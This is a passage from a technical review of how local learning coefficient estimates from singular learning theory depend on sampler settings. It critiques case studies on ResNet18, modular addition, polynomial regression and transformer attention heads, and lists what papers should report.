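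Two estimates made with the same settings can still have different biases, because the bias also depends on the curvatures, which change between networks and during training. For example, if a checkpoint has twenty directions of curvature 1 and a later one has curvature 10 in the same directions, the true LLC is 10 at both. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the estimate rises from 1.3 to 6.0, which looks like a large gain in complexity. With γ = 1, it rises only from 9.7 to 10.0.

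A change in the estimate at fixed settings shows that the loss near w* changed, as seen at that temperature and localization. It does not by itself show that the LLC changed. A simple test is to repeat the comparison with a weaker pull toward w* and a longer chain, and see whether the difference remains. In benchmarks on deep linear networks, estimates do preserve the order of the true coefficients, but mostly for networks whose coefficients are far apart.

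Some arguments also need more than the order. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* studies transformers that first learn a general regression method and later replace it with one that memorizes the training tasks. It explains this with the free energy formula, under which a Bayesian learner prefers the simpler, less accurate solution until

$$\frac{\log n}{n} < \frac{\Delta L}{\Delta\lambda},$$

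where ΔL is the loss advantage of the complex solution and Δλ its extra complexity. If Δλ = 50 and ΔL = 0.001, the switch comes at about 670,000 examples. An estimator that finds half of every coefficient gives Δλ = 25 and puts the switch at about 320,000. The paper makes only the qualitative prediction, that memorizing more tasks should take a higher LLC and that this LLC should overtake the general solution's at about the point where the general solution becomes transient. Its estimates bear this out, except that the LLC of the memorizing solution unexpectedly stops rising above 32 tasks. That use of the estimates is defensible. Predicting when the switch happens from the same numbers would not be.

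### The ResNet18 study

In the best-known relative comparison, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 images with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and varied one training setting at a time: five learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, seven batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, and ten momentum values from 0 to 0.9. They repeated each configuration with five random seeds and estimated the LLC every 1,000 or 2,500 training steps.

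The sampler was calibrated once for each set of runs, and the resulting settings were used at every checkpoint of every run. Negative estimates and divergent chains were removed by hand.

Runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or higher momentum had lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Training loss reached zero in most runs, so it couldn't be used to compare the configurations, but the LLC estimates still differed between them. Repeating the learning-rate and batch-size experiments with momentum, or with an explicit penalty on the size of the weights, gave similar results.

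The pattern held across seeds, but the seeds vary the initialization, the training path and the sampler's noise, so they would not expose a bias that every run shares. As shown in an earlier section, these chains were too short to settle in directions with curvature below about 0.36. The estimate behaves like a count of directions above that level and like a measure of steepness well below it.

Training at a high learning rate tends to end in flatter places, because gradient descent with learning rate η is unstable along any direction with curvature above 2/η. That limit is 400 at the lowest learning rate in the study and 10 at the highest. At the study's settings, a direction of curvature 1 contributes 0.46 to the estimate and a direction of curvature 0.1 contributes 0.12, although each should contribute 0.5. A tenfold flattening could therefore cut part of the estimate to about a quarter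 without changing the true LLC. Flattening can't explain the whole trend, because momentum raises the stability limit on a quadratic loss, yet the estimates fell with momentum too. Rerunning the estimator on a few of the final checkpoints with chains ten times as long would show how much of the trend comes from steepness.

The same paper contains a smaller test of a theoretical prediction. Entropy-SGD is designed to minimize the local free energy, from which the LLC estimator derives, so Lau and colleagues expected it to find minima with lower LLC estimates than ordinary SGD does. They trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on MNIST 80 times with each optimizer, and the estimates were lower for entropy-SGD. All the estimates were around 1,000 and varied little between runs.

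I count this as less than moderate support, because entropy-SGD also favors minima that are flat in the ordinary sense, so a plain sharpness measure would probably have passed the same test.

### Fixed settings or retuned ones?

Researchers who estimate the local learning coefficient at many checkpoints must choose whether to use the same sampler settings for all of them. The same settings may work badly for some checkpoints. Retuning them for each checkpoint improves the sampling, but the estimates may then no longer measure the same thing.

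Wang and colleagues faced this choice when measuring a different quantity, the approximate rank of the Hessian, which is the number of eigenvalues above some threshold. Their fixed method used one threshold throughout training. The threshold had to accommodate the largest eigenvalue that ever appeared, about 5,000, so the method had little resolution early on, when the eigenvalues were much smaller. Their adaptive method set the threshold to a constant fraction of the largest eigenvalue at each checkpoint. This improved the resolution but changed the function being measured from one checkpoint to the next. The fixed curve barely moved early in training, the adaptive curve was uninterpretable, and they call both results inconclusive. They suggest, among other things, a compromise that keeps settings constant within each stage of training.

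For the LLC there is a better solution, because the settings play two different roles. γ and nβ define the distribution that the sampler should draw from, while the step size ε and the chain length determine only how well it does so. Cai makes a similar distinction, calling the width of the Gaussian pull a "scale index" and the chain length a "consistency control". If γ and nβ are held fixed, estimates at different checkpoints therefore target the same quantity even if ε or the number of steps changes, provided that the chains settle.

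Suppose a network has twenty directions of curvature 1 early in training and twenty of curvature 100 later, with a true LLC of 10 both times. With nβ = 30, γ = 1 and a fixed step size of 0.001, the estimates are 9.8 and 40, because the step is far too large for the later checkpoint. If only the later checkpoint's step size is cut to 0.00001, the estimates are 9.8 and 10.1. Using the smaller step size at both checkpoints would also work, but the early one would then need about 10,000 steps instead of 100.

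The separation breaks down when the chains don't settle. In a very short chain, 2/(εT) plays the role of γ, so ε and the number of steps T become part of the definition too, and retuning them changes the answer. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, for example, calibrated the sampler on attention heads at one checkpoint and then scaled the settings by hand for larger parts of the model. At nβ = 1.77, a head's chain of 160 steps settles only in directions with curvature above about 140, and the full model's chain of 210 steps only above about 540. If most curvatures are lower, each estimate is roughly a multiple of the Hessian's trace, and the multiplier is 3.8 times larger for a head than for the full model. A head could then score higher than the model that contains it, as it does in the last column of the table. Comparing one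 head with itself across checkpoints avoids this problem.

The paper's loss counts the prediction error only where the next token is a closing bracket, but divides by the number of all positions. As the paper notes, the loss's scale therefore also depends on how often closing brackets occur. Doubling the loss everywhere leaves the true LLC unchanged but doubles an estimate that tracks the trace.

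### Modular addition

Modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some $p$) is a standard test because researchers know a good deal about how small networks solve it. These networks often memorize the training pairs first and generalize to unseen pairs much later, a delay known as grokking.

A 2023 hackathon project estimated learning coefficients for one-hidden-layer networks that had learned addition modulo $p$. The estimates, averaged over five runs for each of five values of $p$, grew linearly with $p$, as theory predicts for an idealized network, and were within a factor of two of the predicted values. As a control, the project trained the same architecture on a random commutative operation, which a network can only memorize. These estimates grew roughly as $p^2$, as does the number of pairs to memorize, although the fit got worse above $p = 25$.

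This is one of the better tests of relative values because theory predicts two different growth laws, and a sampler that found a constant fraction of every coefficient would still reproduce both. The estimates were also fairly insensitive to how many copies of the addition algorithm a network had learned. For the largest $p$, networks with four to seven copies had estimates within about 10% of one another. The test doesn't support conclusions about the constant. The measured slope was about twice the prediction for a single copy, and the proposed explanation, that the sampler explores solutions with two copies, was a guess made after the fact.

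The project also made estimates during training, when the weights aren't at a minimum. It stopped the chain from moving along the starting gradient, because that slope otherwise pushes estimates negative. The resulting curve followed the held-out loss, although the estimator used only training data. Restricting the chain this way changes the quantity being estimated, so such a curve needs its own label.

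Lakkapragada used modular addition with $p = 53$ to test whether the time a network takes to grok depends exponentially on the drop in its free energy. He trained 500 networks, of which 168 grokked, and estimated the LLC before and after the transition. The fitted slope had the predicted sign, but the fit was weak. A second test used 60 small networks from the toy model of superposition, where the weights pass through several distinct arrangements during training. The slope had the wrong sign, and the sign flipped when he used a different rule for detecting transitions. He calls that result inconclusive. The free energy adds $n$ times the loss to λ̂ log n, so an LLC estimate that is wrong by a constant factor gives the two terms the wrong relative weight. He doesn't report nβ, which would help in judging the size of that error.

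### When a sampling error looks like a discovery

The same paper has a clearer example of an estimate that ran without trouble but led to a wrong conclusion. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree $d$, up to about 1,000, to 500 data points whose inputs lay between −1 and 1 or in a narrower interval. A polynomial model is regular, so he expected an LLC of about $d/2$. The estimates were lower than that, and lower still for narrower intervals. He concluded that restricting the inputs makes different polynomials coincide, and so makes the model degenerate.

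That can't be right. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so they can't agree on any interval. The restricted model is as regular as the unrestricted one.

Weak curvature explains the result better. When the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the term $x^{10}$ is never larger than 0.001, and the curvature of a squared-error loss in its coefficient is about 5×10⁻⁸. If nβ was about 80, as β = 1/log n gives for 500 examples, the localization term at γ = 1 reduces that coefficient's contribution to the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.000002. Narrower intervals make the curvatures smaller and the estimates lower, as he observed. For the highest degrees there is a second cause, since 500 data points can constrain at most 500 directions and the training loss is completely flat in the others.

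He had tuned the sampler "for stability", and a strong pull makes the chain stable in such directions. Halving γ would have raised the estimates, revealing that they depended on γ.

In his other two experiments, he tested linear networks and autoencoders. For a two-layer linear network of width 100 with a bottleneck of $r$ units, the theoretical LLC is $100r - 0.5r^2$, and the curve fitted to his estimates was $87.3r - 0.43r^2$. The fitted curve is between 87% and 89% of the true value across the whole range, which is good evidence that relative values are reliable in this family. For autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it, the estimates grew almost perfectly linearly with the number of dimensions in the data. He used a step size 100 times smaller there, with the same number of steps, so the chains settled only in directions where nβ times the curvature exceeded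 about 50. Each extra dimension adds about the same amount of variance to the input, and the Hessian's trace may well grow linearly for that reason alone. Without a theoretical value for the autoencoder, we can't tell whether the linear growth in the estimates reflects the LLC or only the trace.

### Does a change in the estimate mean that a circuit formed?

Much of the interest in the LLC comes from interpretability research, which tries to find a network's circuits, the groups of weights that each carry out a particular computation. A sudden change in the LLC estimate would be a convenient sign that a circuit had formed.

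The strongest support comes from Wang and colleagues, who followed the estimates for their transformer's 16 attention heads through training and grouped the heads by the shape of the curves. The groups matched a classification based on what the heads do, such as attending to the previous token or continuing a repeated sequence. When they switched the sampling data from general text to computer code, one of two otherwise similar heads had a much higher estimate. They predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code, and the examples in which removing the head worsened predictions the most supported this. Groupings fitted to one training run also applied to three others, with a few exceptions.

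This design is convincing because an independent method checks each reading, but it doesn't settle what the estimate measures. The final ranking of the heads was close to their ranking by resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on a different input, and similar to their ranking by the Hessian's trace. The ranking therefore seems robust, but it would be much the same if the estimates partly measured sharpness, as the formula suggests they do at these settings.

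A 2026 forum study tested the claim in the other direction, using the toy model of superposition with two hidden units. It looked for a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.8 to 2. Of 20 training runs that were identical except for their seeds, only about a quarter showed a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC estimate was higher at the jump than at random points of the same run. But the network's features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, and the estimate didn't reflect this.

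The author then ran a control at a sparsity of 0.3, where the network keeps two features and no such transition happens. The estimate drifted about three times as much as it did at a sparsity of 0.7, where transitions occur. The author concluded that drift in the LLC mostly reflects general changes during training, and that the estimate is useful only for confirming what other measures show.

The control was a good idea, and anyone who infers circuits from an LLC curve should run one. The factor of three is harder to interpret. If sparsity has its usual meaning of the probability that a feature is zero, features are active 70% of the time at a sparsity of 0.3 and 30% of the time at 0.7. The mean square of the inputs is then 2.3 times as large at 0.3 as at 0.7, which makes the loss steeper by about the same factor. An estimate that partly tracks steepness would therefore drift more at 0.3.

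Even with a perfect estimator, a change in the LLC would not be enough to conclude that a particular circuit formed. The LLC summarizes the complexity of everything the network has learned, so it can rise because one circuit formed, because many small associations improved, or because one circuit formed while another dissolved.

### Complexity relative to a model and its data

A correct LLC also need not match the complexity of the task. The one-weight model from the first section blends a trivial function with a random lookup table. The loss is quadratic around the trivial function, which gives an LLC of 1/2, but rises like $w^{16}$ around the lookup table, which gives an LLC of only 1/16.

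Lau and colleagues offer the example partly in reply to Joar Skalse, who published a criticism of singular learning theory in 2023. As they report it, he objects to the claim that the theory explains why neural networks prefer simple functions. A model prefers solutions with a low LLC because they occupy more volume, and "simple" in this sense just means that the model prefers them, so it is a tautology to say that networks prefer simple functions because they prefer a low LLC.

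They concede this, since a different architecture can reverse the ranking of the same two functions, but they argue that the example is contrived. In their view, the weights of a real network define an algorithm instead of just blending two ready-made functions, which makes the weights more like source code than tuning knobs. As a direction for research, they suggest that the LLC of neural networks may be to some extent independent of the architecture, which would be a real explanation of the preference for simplicity. They also note that the link between a low LLC and what a model learns is rigorous only for Bayesian learning, and that they only suspect it holds for SGD.

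Lakkapragada mentions a case that resembles the contrived one. On a regression task with sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorized the data had a lower estimate than a linear model that used sine waves as its inputs and generalized. He left the result out of his main experiments, and the sampler may have caused it, but the theory doesn't rule it out. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* accounts for the same dependence by assigning no LLC to the ideal regression methods and estimating it only for transformers that approximate them.

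An estimate depends on the data as well as the model. An attention head's estimates on code and on general text are two different quantities, which is why the comparison by Wang and colleagues was informative. Similarly, an estimate on a convenient validation set describes the network's complexity with respect to that set.

### Can a project rely on the library?

People who work on the estimator disagree about how much its users need to know. According to one guide to estimating the learning coefficient, readers who only want the number for their own project can use the library without knowing all the details. The guide's explanations are meant for people who want to improve the estimation method. This position has some merit, since few users of a statistical package could derive its formulas, and none of the failures in this section's examples came from misunderstanding Watanabe's proof.

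Lau and colleagues insist that users tune the sampler separately for each model size, and Wang and colleagues found that tuning was important for the final LLC results. They also found that changing the settings did little to the Hessian's trace except add or remove noise. They still preferred the LLC, but its settings can't be left at their defaults.

The two views differ less than they seem to, because "the details" covers two kinds of knowledge. A user can take the derivation from free energy on trust, but needs to know how γ, nβ, ε and the chain length affect the estimate. The polynomial experiment shows what can go wrong without that knowledge. The chains were stable, the trend was smooth, and the explanation was plausible under singular learning theory. To recognize the error, a user only needed to know that a pull of γ = 1 hides weakly curved directions.

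### What a paper should report

An estimate can't be reproduced, compared or corrected if its settings are missing. Lakkapragada lists ε, γ and the number of steps but not nβ, so readers can't work out which directions the pull suppressed. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* gives every setting and discloses that its averages include the burn-in steps, so readers can calculate the distortion this causes.

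A paper that uses LLC estimates should give at least the following:

- **The loss and the data.** Whether the loss is a sum or an average over tokens, which examples the sampler used and how many, and any term, such as weight decay, that training included and sampling left out.
- **The sampler.** The update rule as the code implements it, including any preconditioning, the library version, and ε, γ, nβ, batch size, chains, steps and burn-in.
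- **The baseline.** How many examples went into the loss at w*, and how far gradient descent from w* can still lower that loss, multiplied by nβ.
- **The calibration.** Which checkpoints the authors tuned on, which criterion they used, and whether the settings then stayed fixed.
- **The chains.** Loss traces for a few typical checkpoints and for the worst one, with the spread between chains.
- **The failures.** How many chains diverged or gave negative estimates, in which networks, and what the authors did with them, since removing them biases the rest.
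- **The sensitivity of the main result.** The central comparison repeated with γ ten times smaller and with chains several times longer.

The last item matters most for a relative claim, and published work most often lacks it. A ranking or trend that holds under a weaker pull and a longer chain may still not match the true LLCs, but it isn't an artifact of one choice of settings. It also takes little work to compute the Hessian's trace at the same checkpoints and see whether the LLC estimate adds any information beyond it. Another easy check is to run the same analysis on a network in which the supposed event doesn't happen.
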